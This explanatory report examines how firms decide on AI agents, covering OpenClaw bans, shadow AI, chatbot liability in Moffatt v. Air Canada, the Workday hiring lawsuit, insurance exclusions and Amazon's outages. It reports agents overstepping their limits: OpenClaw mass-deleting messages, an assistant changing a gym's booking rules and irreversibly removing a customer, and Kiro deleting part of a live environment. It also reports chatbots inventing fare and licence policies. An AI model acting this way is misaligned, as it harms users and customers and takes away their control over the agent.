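The clearest reports of harm involve agents that made mistakes without any attacker. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that in late February 2026 OpenClaw began mass-deleting messages while Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was experimenting with it. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant in Australia that, in August, changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. The losses were small, but in both cases the agent did something its user had not approved, and choosing websites more carefully would not have prevented it.

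Researchers have also found weaknesses without showing that criminals used them. The browser security company SquareX described several in AI browsers in October 2025. Palo Alto Networks' *Prisma Browser* (2026) reports a flaw that would have let an attacker hijack the Gemini side panel in Google's Chrome. Palo Alto Networks sells a competing browser, which is a reason to discount its sense of urgency but not the flaw. Cyera's *The OpenClaw Security Saga* counted 24,478 servers that were running OpenClaw and that anyone could find on the internet. The count doesn't show whether anything was stolen from those servers or how many belonged to companies.

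Executives at Valere and Meta predicted large corporate losses but described none that had already happened. Valere's chief executive, Guy Pistone, feared that an agent on one developer's machine could reach clients' credit card details and source code, and the Meta executive feared a privacy breach. Yue's mishap supports the Meta executive's judgement about the software, but it probably wasn't his reason for the order because it seems to have happened afterwards.

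The lack of much recorded harm doesn't make the bans unreasonable. OpenClaw had been popular for only a few weeks, many victims of covert data theft would not yet have known about it, and a product that firms keep off their networks has little chance to damage them. The record does weaken the case for treating unapproved products as a separate kind of danger, because AI tools with broad access have also caused harm at firms, including Amazon and Binance, that had approved them.

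### Whether bans push AI use out of sight

The usual objection to a ban is that more employees will use AI tools for work without approval, a practice called shadow AI, and that the firm will then be unable to see what they are doing. Javvad Malik of KnowBe4, a security training company, told Infosecurity Magazine that blanket bans are "rarely sustainable long-term strategies".

Hidden use is common. Gartner (2026) reports a survey of 175 employees in which over 57% used personal generative AI accounts for work and 33% admitted entering sensitive information into unapproved tools. With a sample this small, each figure could be off by about seven percentage points even if the sample was random. Petri's *Shadow AI Is Becoming a Major Enterprise Threat* describes an earlier Gartner survey of 302 security leaders, in which 69% of organisations had evidence or suspicions that staff were using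 prohibited AI tools. The 69% includes firms that had only suspicions. Gartner ran both surveys in 2025, so they may understate use in late 2026.

Token Security, a security company, found unauthorised OpenClaw installations at 22% of its corporate customers, and more than half of those customers had given OpenClaw privileged access, according to The Biggish's *OpenClaw's security flaws expose enterprise risk*. (The article's headline wrongly gives the figure as 22% of installations.) Token Security's customers may not be typical of companies in general.

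None of these figures measures cost, and a sound estimate for 2026 would be hard to produce. A firm can't add up the cost of leaks it never discovers, and it would also have to subtract the value of the time that the hidden tools saved. Gartner predicts that more than 40% of organisations will suffer a security or compliance incident from unauthorised AI by 2030, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner* reports. Those incidents could range from minor policy breaches to serious thefts, so the forecast doesn't show how much they would cost.

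The figures don't show that bans cause hidden use either. An employee with a personal account may work for a firm that bans AI, has no policy, or has approved a poor tool. Testing the objection would require comparing similar firms with and without bans, or measuring use at the same firm before and after one. A simple comparison could mislead, because risky use also leads to bans. Samsung, for example, banned generative AI in 2023 after employees had shared source code and meeting notes with ChatGPT. Gartner (2026) has since argued that excessive restrictions on simple agents drive "shadow development", but it published no data to support this.

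The objection is true by definition in one sense, because a ban makes any continued use unauthorised, but the firm's concern is total risk. Suppose that 300 of a firm's 1,000 employees would use an AI browser if allowed, and that 60 would continue secretly after a ban. The ban would create 60 hidden users but cut total use by 80%. It would make the firm less safe only if each secret user were more than five times as risky as an open one. If 150 continued, each would have to be more than twice as risky.

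Employees who use OpenClaw secretly may well be riskier, because nobody limits the agent's permissions or checks its logs. Security teams can detect OpenClaw on company computers, but Randolph Barr, the CISO of Cequence Security, told TechNewsWorld that people try such tools at home and then bring the habit to work through personal devices. An agent on a home computer is little threat to the employer if it never touches a work account, but it becomes a serious one if the employee connects it to company email, and the company may never find it. A ban is therefore more likely to work if the firm also restricts which devices can open its email and files and offers employees an alternative.

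Security Boulevard's *Gartner's AI Browser Ban* (2025) argues that blocking AI browsers is futile because AI has already spread throughout the enterprise. If a firm's approved office software can read outside email and act on it, blocking AI browsers removes less of the risk than it seems to. But approved software usually comes with a contract, central settings and logs that a browser downloaded by an employee lacks.

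### Ways to allow some use

On 1 May 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA published joint guidance on AI agents with the US National Security Agency and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK (CISA, 2026). The agencies advised organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, never to give them broad or unrestricted access, and to increase their autonomy in stages. Though they did not call for a ban, they also suggested that organisations consider whether they could reduce risk by using a simpler solution or dropping a low-value process.

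A sponsor could fairly object that this guidance rules out many of the most valuable uses, since an agent that handles customer accounts or payments poses more than a low risk and needs sensitive data. The agencies accept that loss and want organisations to put containment and the ability to reverse mistakes ahead of efficiency until standards and testing methods mature. Their job is to prevent attacks, and they gain nothing when a firm saves money, so a chief executive should treat the guidance as expert advice on the risks but not on the returns. It still gives a CISO something more useful than a refusal, because most of its recommendations are conditions that engineers can put in place.

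| Measure | What it involves | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated machine | The agent runs on a separate computer without company accounts or sensitive files | The firm learns little about how useful the agent is in real work |
| Approved software list | The agent may use only tools and versions that the firm has checked | Outsiders can still mislead an approved tool |
| Narrow permissions | The agent can reach only what one task needs, with access that expires afterwards | It can still do damage within that task |
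| Human approval | A person confirms actions that are costly or hard to reverse | People may approve without reading |
| Time-limited ban | Nobody uses the tool until a set date, when the firm decides again | The firm loses any benefit in the meantime |

Valere tried the first and last of these. About a week after its ban, Pistone let the research team run OpenClaw on an employee's old computer to look for flaws and possible fixes. The team advised limiting who could give the agent orders and putting a password on its control panel if the panel was connected to the internet. They also warned that users must "accept that the bot can be tricked". Pistone then gave a team 60 days to find out whether they could make OpenClaw secure enough for business, and said Valere would give it up if they couldn't within a reasonable time. He thought whoever succeeded would benefit commercially, which gave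 him a reason to keep looking that many CISOs lack.

Approved lists matter because OpenClaw users can extend it with add-ons from a public marketplace. Assured (2026) advises firms to forbid arbitrary downloads from the marketplace and to replace long-lived passwords with credentials that soon expire. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a calendar assistant that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. If its access were limited to those meetings, the user would lose nothing and an attacker could learn much less.

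The agencies want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need human approval. Approval takes time, though. If an agent requests approval for 200 actions a day and each check takes 30 seconds, someone spends an hour and 40 minutes a day on them and will probably start approving requests without reading them. If the agent requests approval only for the ten actions that send data outside the firm or delete records, the checks take five minutes and each one gets more attention.

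A time-limited ban needs conditions as well as a date, or the firm may just renew it. For an AI browser, a CISO could promise to allow a pilot once administrators can switch off the agent on chosen websites, the vendor has agreed not to train on the firm's data, and testers have tried and failed to make the browser send out planted dummy files. The sponsor then knows what to ask the vendor for. The firm should also decide in advance what happens if nobody has done the tests by the deadline. Otherwise, a CISO who prefers to keep the ban can prolong it by leaving the tests undone.

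### What had changed by late 2026

Gartner does not appear to have withdrawn its advice on AI browsers, but its later work on related products was less absolute. In February 2026, according to Palo Alto Networks, two of the three analysts behind the advice helped write a guide to secure enterprise browsers, which let a firm control what employees do on the web. In May, three months after urging administrators to get rid of OpenClaw, Gartner offered a Chinese-language webinar, *AI智能体与OpenClaw的安全风险与防御策略* (2026), that covered how to use it safely.

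Later that month a Gartner analyst, Shiva Varma, blamed failures with AI agents on firms that treat them as "either locked down or fully trusted". Gartner now recommends four levels of control, for agents that only read, agents that advise, agents that act with approval and agents that act alone. It did not apply the levels to AI browsers, and they fit awkwardly with blocking all such browsers. A sidebar that summarises a page mostly just reads, while a browser agent that buys a flight acts. But Gartner's lightest controls are meant for agents that can read only defined sources of data, which excludes a sidebar that can see every open tab. A firm could reconcile the two positions by allowing the sidebar on selected websites and blocking the agent.

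The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) described real productivity gains alongside serious risks, and directed readers to an official case study on deploying the software responsibly.

Meta has not publicly reversed its executive's order. Tech Brew reported that the company bought Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but the purchase does not show that Meta now allows OpenClaw on its laptops. Pistone's 60 days would have ended in the spring, and Valere does not seem to have announced a decision.

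Those who had refused OpenClaw changed their positions less than the software changed. Version 2.0, released at the end of August, added stronger isolation, role-based permissions, approval controls and better records of what the agent does. Franzen (2026) judged in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding* that it increasingly had the security features firms wanted, but that these were not necessarily switched on by default. A CISO who had refused the February version because it was insecure by default would still need to check the settings.

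OpenClaw's own developers conceded in September that most organisations still refused to use it. Lin (2026), in *OpenClaw Enterprise*, wrote that IT departments banned such agents by default and that organisations first wanted stronger common standards for security and governance. Lin was announcing a business version meant to meet that demand, so he had a reason to stress the problem, though not to exaggerate his product's unpopularity. He said the new version was ready for internal pilots, with a full release due later in the year. The two companies he named as running pilots were OpenAI, where the business version originated, and Red Hat, which helped develop it, so neither was an independent customer that had lifted a ban.

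## How legal exposure and unclear ownership hold up decisions

A general counsel can object to an AI system even if it has never been hacked, because it might make a promise that the firm has to keep, reject job applicants unlawfully, or cause a loss that neither the vendor nor an insurer will cover. The project then waits while lawyers work out who would pay in each case. Projects also wait because several executives each believe the decision is theirs.

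### A chatbot's false promise

Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers on 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page with the airline's rule, which excluded claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price flights and applied for a partial refund within a week. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

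In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for misleading information from its chatbot. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. He found negligent misrepresentation, which requires that a company owed the customer a duty of care and carelessly made a false or misleading statement, and that the customer reasonably relied on it and lost something as a result. He saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

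The decision did not come from a court, as Business Law Today notes, so it has limited legal weight. The law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* adds that it is unclear whether the chatbot was AI-based, and Moffatt used it before ChatGPT's release. But Rivers's reasoning didn't depend on the technology, so it would apply equally to a language model that invents a refund policy.

The airline bore a trivial loss, but a general counsel worries about the same mistake happening thousands of times. Suppose a chatbot handles a million conversations a year and gives one customer in a thousand a false promise worth C$650. If they all claim, the firm pays C$650,000. If the chatbot also saves C$3 million in staff time, the firm should still launch it, and a general counsel who refused because of Moffatt's case would cost the firm C$2.35 million.

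The firm can rarely pass much of this loss to the vendor, because software contracts commonly cap the vendor's liability at about a year's fees. It can protect itself better by having the chatbot quote approved text on refunds and prices and hand unusual questions to staff. Business Law Today also recommends warning customers about the tool's limits. A warning might not have helped Air Canada, since Rivers found Moffatt's reliance reasonable even though the correct rule was one click away. A contract term might have helped, but although the airline tried to rely on its conditions of carriage, it never gave the tribunal the relevant part, so the case doesn't show that such terms fail.

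Some AI errors lose a company customers without ever leading to a legal case. In April 2025 an AI support agent at Cursor, which makes tools for programmers, told users that their licences worked on only one device. Fortune (2026) reports that customers cancelled subscriptions and that the company then had to explain that no such policy existed. Requiring staff to answer questions about licence restrictions might have kept those customers, whereas no contract term would have brought them back.

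### AI screening of job applicants

Derek Mobley says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at employers that use Workday's hiring software, and that all of them rejected him. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its AI tools discriminate by race, age and disability. His age claim relies on disparate impact, the legal theory that a selection method can be unlawful if it disproportionately excludes a protected group, even unintentionally. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) lists what such a plaintiff must prove: a significant disparity, a specific practice, and a causal link between them. If 20% of applicants under 40 pass a screening tool and only 10% of older applicants do, the plaintiff can show a disparity but must still prove that the tool caused it.

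In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case against Workday go ahead on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit* explains her reasoning that an employer cannot escape liability by delegating hiring to a third party, and that the third party can be liable too. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval to a nationwide group of applicants aged 40 and over. That approval only lets the plaintiffs notify people who might want to join, and each applicant has to opt in, so Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday’s AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* (2025) makes it sound more final than it was. In June 2026 Lin also allowed claims under California law and a claim that the software screens out people with disabilities through indirect signs such as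 gaps in employment, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to refuse class status for the other claims, and she will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the 15,000. It also argues that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is weak evidence that the tools are fair, because most applicants to most employers are rejected or hear nothing. But the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, and no court has yet found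 that the software discriminates.

Workday's defence should worry an employer's general counsel about as much as Mobley's accusation. The company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", and a spokesperson said in ITPro's *'The claims in the suit are false'* that customers keep "full control of their hiring process". If the court agrees, people who believe the tools harmed them will have to sue the employers; otherwise, they may be able to sue both Workday and the employers. A presidential order of April 2025 directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases lower priority, but private plaintiffs can still bring them.

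Some states have also made it harder for employers to blame the software. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that since 1 October 2026 Connecticut employers cannot defend a discrimination claim by pointing to their use of an automated tool. The state's human rights commission may consider evidence of bias testing, though testing doesn't guarantee protection. New York City requires a yearly independent bias audit and counts each day of unlawful use as a separate violation. At the maximum rates of $500 for the first violation and $1,500 for each later one, 100 days would cost an employer $149,000. Mills cites a state audit that found the city has enforced this law poorly, so few employers can have faced a fine that large.

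Fisher Phillips, which represents employers, advises them to ask vendors for documents on bias testing and assurances of non-discrimination. An indemnity, the vendor's promise to pay for claims that its tool causes, would also shift some of the loss to the vendor. The employer also needs its own records of which features it switched on, which applicants the software scored, and how many people in each group passed the screening. These records would help settle the question Workday and the plaintiffs are now arguing about and let the employer correct a disparity before anyone sues.

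### Confidentiality, privilege and copyright

The general counsel shares the CISO's fear of leaks and also worries about losing legal privilege, which lets a client keep confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice out of court. In the US, a client can lose that protection by sharing the communication with an outsider. If a manager pasted the general counsel's memo about a possible product recall into a consumer chatbot, an injured customer's lawyers could argue that the firm had given up privilege. If a judge agreed, the memo would become evidence. The firm would bear the whole loss, and an indemnity could not make the memo confidential again.

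A business contract reduces the legal risk of sharing privileged material with an AI vendor if it binds the vendor to confidentiality, forbids training on the firm's data, and limits who at the vendor may read prompts. These terms make the vendor look more like an email provider, which firms already trust with privileged messages, than an unrelated outsider. Security staff also want a full record of prompts and answers, such as the one JPMorganChase keeps, which puts them in conflict with the legal department because opponents in a lawsuit can demand that record. The firm has to choose a retention period that both departments can accept, and stop deleting records when it expects litigation.

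Legal departments take these risks themselves. *Corporate Inaction on AI Casts a Long Shadow* (Zimick, 2026) reports that 36% of professionals in corporate tax, legal and compliance work admit to using AI tools their organisation has not approved. Zimick is an executive at Thomson Reuters, which sells AI products to these departments, and concludes that they need specialised tools. Even so, the figure makes it awkward for a general counsel to tell other departments to wait.

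Copyright risk is easier to handle by contract. If a language model produces text or images that closely resemble someone's protected work, the owner may sue the firm that published them. Since 2023, several large vendors have promised to defend business customers against such claims and pay any damages, typically on the condition that the customer leaves the vendor's filters on and does not deliberately try to copy. Lawyers therefore check whether the planned use meets the conditions and whether the contract's general cap on liability applies. Suppose a firm pays a vendor $300,000 a year, the cap equals one year's fees, and a copyright claim costs $2 million. The firm pays $1.7 million if the cap applies and nothing if its lawyers have negotiated an exception, so a couple of weeks' delay over this clause may be well worth it.

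An indemnity doesn't give a firm ownership of what a model produces. US copyright protects only what humans create, so a firm may be unable to stop a rival from copying a logo that came entirely from a model. This matters for a brand or a software product but hardly at all for an internal summary.

### Insurers' exclusions for generative AI

Firms have usually relied on insurance for losses they cannot pass to a vendor, and in 2026 some of that cover became less certain. In January the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk that writes standard policy wording for insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurers had asked for them, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The broadest exclusion removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and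 "personal and advertising injury" arising from generative AI. Personal and advertising injury includes libel, some invasions of privacy, and copyright infringement in advertisements. ISO's narrower *Exclusion* (2025) removes cover only for this category.

By July, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes was seeing more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use the AI exclusions, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). An insurer that gets permission may still not have added them to any particular policy. Darryl Smith of the law firm Clyde & Co told Insurance News that the 2026 renewals would give the first real indication of how widely insurers meant to use them.

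The exclusion's wording invites disputes because it applies to any injury "arising out of" generative AI. Suppose an employee drafts an advertisement with a chatbot, rewrites half of it, and adds a false statement about a rival. The insurer could attribute the injury to the AI draft, and the firm could attribute it to the employee's edit. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects fights over such coverage. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, reports that John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" if insurers adopt broad exclusions. Marsh has a commercial interest because it arranges cover, but its clients would be the ones arguing over the wording.

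Policies that don't mention AI can cause disputes too. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a report which found that most insurers still don't address AI, so firms may have to argue about claims under their cyber and professional liability policies. The law firm Fenwick compares this with the early years of cyberattacks, when older policies didn't mention the risk. Insurers then excluded it and eventually sold separate cover for it. If AI follows the same path, firms will be able to buy back some of the lost protection. The premium would also give the sponsor and the general counsel an outside estimate of the risk, which they now have to guess.

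The January exclusions would probably have made no difference to Moffatt's claim or Mobley's. Moffatt lost money because of wrong information, and general liability policies don't usually cover that kind of loss, whether or not AI is involved. Mobley's claim is for employment discrimination, which firms normally insure against under a separate policy, and software that ranks applicants may not count as generative AI. A general counsel who cites these exclusions against a hiring tool may be looking at the wrong policy. It is more useful to check every relevant policy before renewal and ask the insurer to confirm in writing which major uses it covers. The firm bears whatever remains uninsured, and the sponsor should include that amount in the project's costs.

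### Six executives who each claimed AI agents

Even after the lawyers have finished, someone has to make the decision. In *Who in the C-Suite Should Own AI?*, the management scholar Toby Stuart (2026) describes a large US insurer, which he does not name, where nobody could agree on who that was, so the chief executive called a meeting to settle who owned AI. The recruiter Rob Andrews retells the case in *Who Owns AI?* and dates the meeting to January 2026.

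The chief information officer said AI was technology infrastructure. The chief operating officer said agents belonged to the workflows they ran. The chief financial officer pointed out that AI was already making underwriting decisions that affected profit, and the chief risk officer called autonomous systems a new source of risk. The head of human resources considered agents a new kind of worker. The chief data officer said nothing worked without her data governance. The meeting ended without a decision, and the company later advertised for a chief AI officer.

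All six had a point, because an agent that processes claims is at once software, a business process, a stream of payments, a risk, a substitute for staff and a user of customer data. Stuart draws on the sociologist Andrew Abbott, who studied how professions compete for control of work when circumstances change. The contest over agents is serious because whoever sets an agent's permissions and budget increasingly controls the company's decisions.

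Stuart recommends assigning each AI-related decision to a named executive instead of asking who owns AI. In Andrews's account, the business leader decides what an agent is for and how to measure its success. The chief information officer decides how to build and maintain it, and the chief data officer sets the rules for data. The CRO and the general counsel set the risk limits and decide which cases must go to a person. Human resources decides how people and agents share responsibility, and finance judges the investment. A chief AI officer, if there is one, keeps this list of assignments up to date and calls the others together when a new use case doesn't fit it.

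Andrews adds that every week of such a dispute puts a company further behind, but he offers no measurement of this. He also recruits executives and advises on company culture, so he benefits when firms see the problem as one of leadership.

### Decision rights for an agent that handles claims

A hypothetical insurer, for example, must first settle what its AI agent may decide itself. Insurance Thought Leadership's *What Decision Rights Should AI Have?* argues that most insurers never do this explicitly and leave it to whoever configures the software. *Designing Decision Rights for AI* (Sebastian, Weill and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, developed from 30 interviews with executives, for dividing decisions between people and AI according to how ambiguous and risky they are. A claim for a cracked windscreen under a clear policy is low in ambiguity and risk, while a disputed injury claim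 is high in both. The insurer therefore lets the agent pay clear claims of up to $2,000. The agent must pass all other claims to staff and may never refuse one.

| Decision | Who decides | Whom they consult first |
|---|---|---|
| Launch the agent | Chief operating officer | CRO, general counsel, CISO, finance, human resources |
| Set the highest acceptable error rate | CRO | Chief operating officer, general counsel |
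| Choose the model and connect it to the payment system | Chief information officer | CISO |
| Decide which customer files the agent can open | Chief data officer | General counsel, CISO |
| Pause the agent | Chief operating officer, CRO, chief information officer or CISO, each acting alone | Nobody |
| Restart it | Chief operating officer | The executive who paused it |
| Raise the $2,000 limit | Chief operating officer | The same people as for the launch |
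| Settle a disagreement | Chief executive, within five working days | The executives who disagree |

The insurer should treat pausing the agent differently from refusing it. Suppose, using invented figures, that the agent handles 100,000 claims a year and saves $20 on each, or $2 million in total. If it overpays 1% of them by an average of $500, the errors cost $500,000 and the insurer's net gain is $1.5 million. The insurer would break even at an error rate of 4%, so the CRO might require a pause at 2%.

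Pausing the agent for a day costs about $5,500 in lost savings, because staff handle the claims instead. If a fault made the agent overpay every claim by $500, each day it kept running would cost about $137,000. The insurer can therefore afford to let four executives pause the agent without asking anyone. Refusing the launch would cost $1.5 million a year, so one accountable person should make that decision, with a quick appeal to the chief executive.

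Many firms seem to be stricter about pauses. State of AI's *AI Decision Rights* cites a survey by the accounting firm EY of 500 leaders at US technology companies. In half of the companies, AI governance leaders could halt a high-priority project on their own, and in 42% they needed approval from the chief executive or the board. Halting a whole project is a bigger step than pausing a running agent, though, so some firms may allow pauses more freely.

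The table would not end every argument. Telling the agent to be more generous to long-standing customers, for example, changes its purpose, cost and error rate, so three executives could each claim the decision. Consultation can also turn into a veto if the chief operating officer waits for five opinions and one never arrives. It helps to set a deadline after which the chief operating officer may decide without the missing opinion. Stuart himself expects the competition over AI to continue as the technology changes. His proposal is sensible, but he has not shown that firms that adopt it decide faster.

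### Cox Media Group's alliance of legal and IT

In *Put the General Counsel in Charge of AI Strategy*, Greenberg (2026), the chief legal officer of the broadcaster Cox Media Group, proposes that a company's top lawyer lead its AI strategy. He quotes an executive at a very large company who said of its AI committee, "We talk about AI for hours and make no decisions." He argues that a new chief AI officer would start without allies, and that IT is too busy defending the firm against cyberattacks. Legal staff, in his view, already see how every department works, know how to manage risk and have less of a stake than others in which department wins.

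In his model, IT handles infrastructure, security and technical integration. The general counsel leads a steering group and sets the policies and training. Legal operations staff, who manage the legal department's technology and processes, deal with vendors and look for tools that other departments could use. The general counsel often also serves as corporate secretary and so has direct access to the board.

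Greenberg reports that his legal team introduced an AI-enabled system for managing contracts about three years earlier. While mapping how vendor contracts moved through the company, the staff found that the system could also replace a procurement process that took three weeks per vendor. Within six months the process took less than five days. Finance kept control of spending but no longer ran the workflow.

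The improvement is large and plausible, but Greenberg is describing his own project and has nothing to compare it with. Much of the gain may have come from mapping a clumsy process, which another department could also have done. The gain also isn't evidence that Cox Media Group approves AI projects faster. But requests for AI tools often stall during vendor negotiations, so quicker contracting would probably help.

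One objection to making the general counsel responsible for AI deployment is that the same person would be promoting the technology and checking it. Suppose the general counsel has told the board that ten AI tools will be running by December, and the tenth vendor refuses to indemnify the firm for copyright claims. The honest legal advice would be to reject the contract, but the general counsel would then miss their own target. The Basel Committee keeps a bank's chief risk officer out of revenue-earning work for a similar reason, but no such rule covers a media company's chief legal officer. The dual role could also weaken legal privilege, which in the US protects legal advice but not business advice. If the general counsel's emails mix the two, the firm may struggle to keep them out of court.

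However, a general counsel who shares responsibility for results has a reason to look for a way to approve a launch, while a reviewer who gains nothing from it tends to refuse too much, as the incentives of CISOs showed. Greenberg asks only that the general counsel have authority to recommend priorities, so someone else could make the final choice, and he accepts that the job won't suit every general counsel. But he doesn't explain who would check the general counsel's own projects. A firm that copied the model could give that task to the CRO or an outside law firm, and have them report to the board's audit committee.

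### How common unclear ownership is

Greenberg supports his case with a survey by Sedgwick, which manages insurance claims for companies. Estrada (2025) reports in *AI governance becomes a board mandate as operational reality lags* that Sedgwick questioned 300 senior leaders at Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the US by revenue. Of these leaders, 70% said their company had an AI risk committee and 41% said it had a dedicated governance team, but only 14% said their company was fully ready to deploy AI. Greenberg concludes that companies have set up committees without establishing governance.

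These numbers are not enough to judge the committees, which would require comparing readiness at firms with and without them. At least 56% of respondents must have had a committee without being fully ready, but the same could be true of almost any precaution, since few executives would call their company fully ready for a technology that changes every few months. Respondents named the pace of change as their main difficulty, ahead of carrying out governance.

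In February and March 2026, Pearl Meyer, which advises on executive pay and leadership, asked 108 executives and directors who was responsible for leading AI (Gerut, 2026, *Boards say the C-suite owns AI strategy. The C-suite doesn’t agree*). Among directors, 90% named the top executives and their direct reports. Among executives, 32% named the top team as a group, 22% the level just below it, 27% individual business leaders, and 17% the heads of functions such as finance and legal.

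The disagreement is smaller than it looks because the directors' answer covers both the top team and the level below, and 54% of executives chose one or the other. The executives who named business leaders may also have been thinking of individual use cases, for which the three lines model makes the business responsible. The percentages are also rough because so few people responded. The two groups differed more clearly when Pearl Meyer asked what made a company ready for AI. Clear ownership and decision rights were among the top three factors for 45% of directors but only 22% of top executives. Peter Thies, who helped write the survey report, said that executives worry less about ownership because so many of them have a part in AI. Even if he is right, a sponsor who needs an approval still has to find someone who can give it.

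Coker (2026), in *Head of AI Security Roles Surge in Large Organizations*, reports findings from the research firm IANS and the recruiter Artico Search that 65% of companies with at least $10 billion in revenue had a head of AI security, compared with 9% of those with $1 billion to $10 billion. Of the larger companies, 47% combined the role with another leadership job and 18% made it a separate position. A head of AI security may shorten the queue for security reviews, but the role doesn't settle who decides. Chief AI officers most often had primary accountability for AI governance, but at only 22% of the largest companies, and CISOs had it at 7%.

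At 14% to 19% of companies, depending on size, no single executive was accountable. Some of these companies have probably neglected to assign accountability, but others may have divided the decisions among several executives, as Stuart recommends. The survey would count both kinds in the same group.

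## What happened at Amazon and Binance when AI tools had broad access

Staff at Amazon and at Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, were already using AI tools when Amazon had a series of outages and Binance was robbed. Amazon's outages followed the spread of AI coding tools, though the company disputes how much the tools contributed. At Binance, thieves took over one of the company's AI tools in the course of stealing about $6.3 billion. In both cases, the damage depended heavily on which people and software had access to important systems, and that access can change long after a pre-launch review.

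### The outages at Amazon

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, had caused outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. In December 2025 Kiro caused a 13-hour outage by deleting and recreating part of its environment, according to Tech Brew (2026). The article says Kiro "took down AWS", which probably exaggerates the scale of the outage. Amazon called the two December outages "extremely limited", according to PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code*. One affected a single service in parts of mainland China, and the other apparently affected nothing visible to customers. AI coding tools did not cause the much larger AWS outage of October 2025, which disrupted Fortnite and Reddit.

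Amazon's shopping site had several serious outages in one week in March 2026. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports that during one of them, millions of customers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for six hours. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, told staff the site's availability "has not been good recently". He asked them to attend a weekly operations meeting that is normally optional.

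The briefing note for that meeting described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning each one affected a lot at once. It listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors and said safeguards for new uses of generative AI were "not yet fully established", according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). The Financial Times's *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reports that Treadwell's note also requires junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for any AI-assisted change.

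### What Amazon disputes

Amazon told Fortune (2026) that only one of the incidents under discussion was related to AI, and that none involved AI-written code or AWS. The root cause of the one that involved AI tools, Amazon said, was an engineer who acted on inaccurate information. The company also denied that junior and mid-level engineers needed senior approval. According to Tessl, which makes tools for AI-assisted programming, Amazon had earlier described the AWS outages as "user error, not AI error" and AI's involvement as a coincidence.

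| Question | Press reports and internal documents | Amazon's account |
|---|---|---|
| What caused the 13-hour AWS outage? | Kiro deleted and recreated part of its environment | An engineer's access controls were wrongly set |
| How far was AI involved in the shopping site's outages? | AI-assisted changes were one factor in a wider trend | One incident was related to AI, and none involved AI-written code |
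| Must a senior engineer approve AI-assisted changes? | Yes, for junior and mid-level engineers | No |

Both sides accept that the outages happened, that engineers were using AI tools in some cases, and that Amazon's managers met to discuss the shopping site's reliability. They disagree about how many incidents involved AI and whether AI or a person was at fault.

The briefing note is fairly strong evidence that some managers thought AI had contributed, because they wrote it for colleagues rather than the public. But they wrote it before the meeting, so it may record a first guess that they later revised. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to blame the user. The approval rule is harder to explain. Treadwell may have meant it only for his own teams, or Amazon may have dropped it after the press reports, but the public record doesn't show which.

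Whether the December incident was "user error" matters more to Amazon's reputation than to a reviewer. Amazon says Kiro requests authorisation by default before it acts, but that the engineer involved had broader permissions. If so, the engineer could presumably have deleted the environment by hand, and Amazon is right that the permissions were at fault. But an engineer would probably have hesitated before deleting a live system. Excessive permissions are more dangerous with an agent that acts without that pause, so a firm needs to tighten them before introducing one.

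### What would have prevented Amazon's outages

In December, AWS had no rule requiring a second person's approval before an agent could delete part of a live system. It later made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. An ordinary pre-launch review might well have approved Kiro, because reviewers would have seen that it requested approval before acting. They would have caught the problem only by testing Kiro with the permissions of the engineer who had the most access, or by requiring that the agent have fewer rights than its user. Such a limit would have slowed work very little, since an agent rarely needs to delete a live environment.

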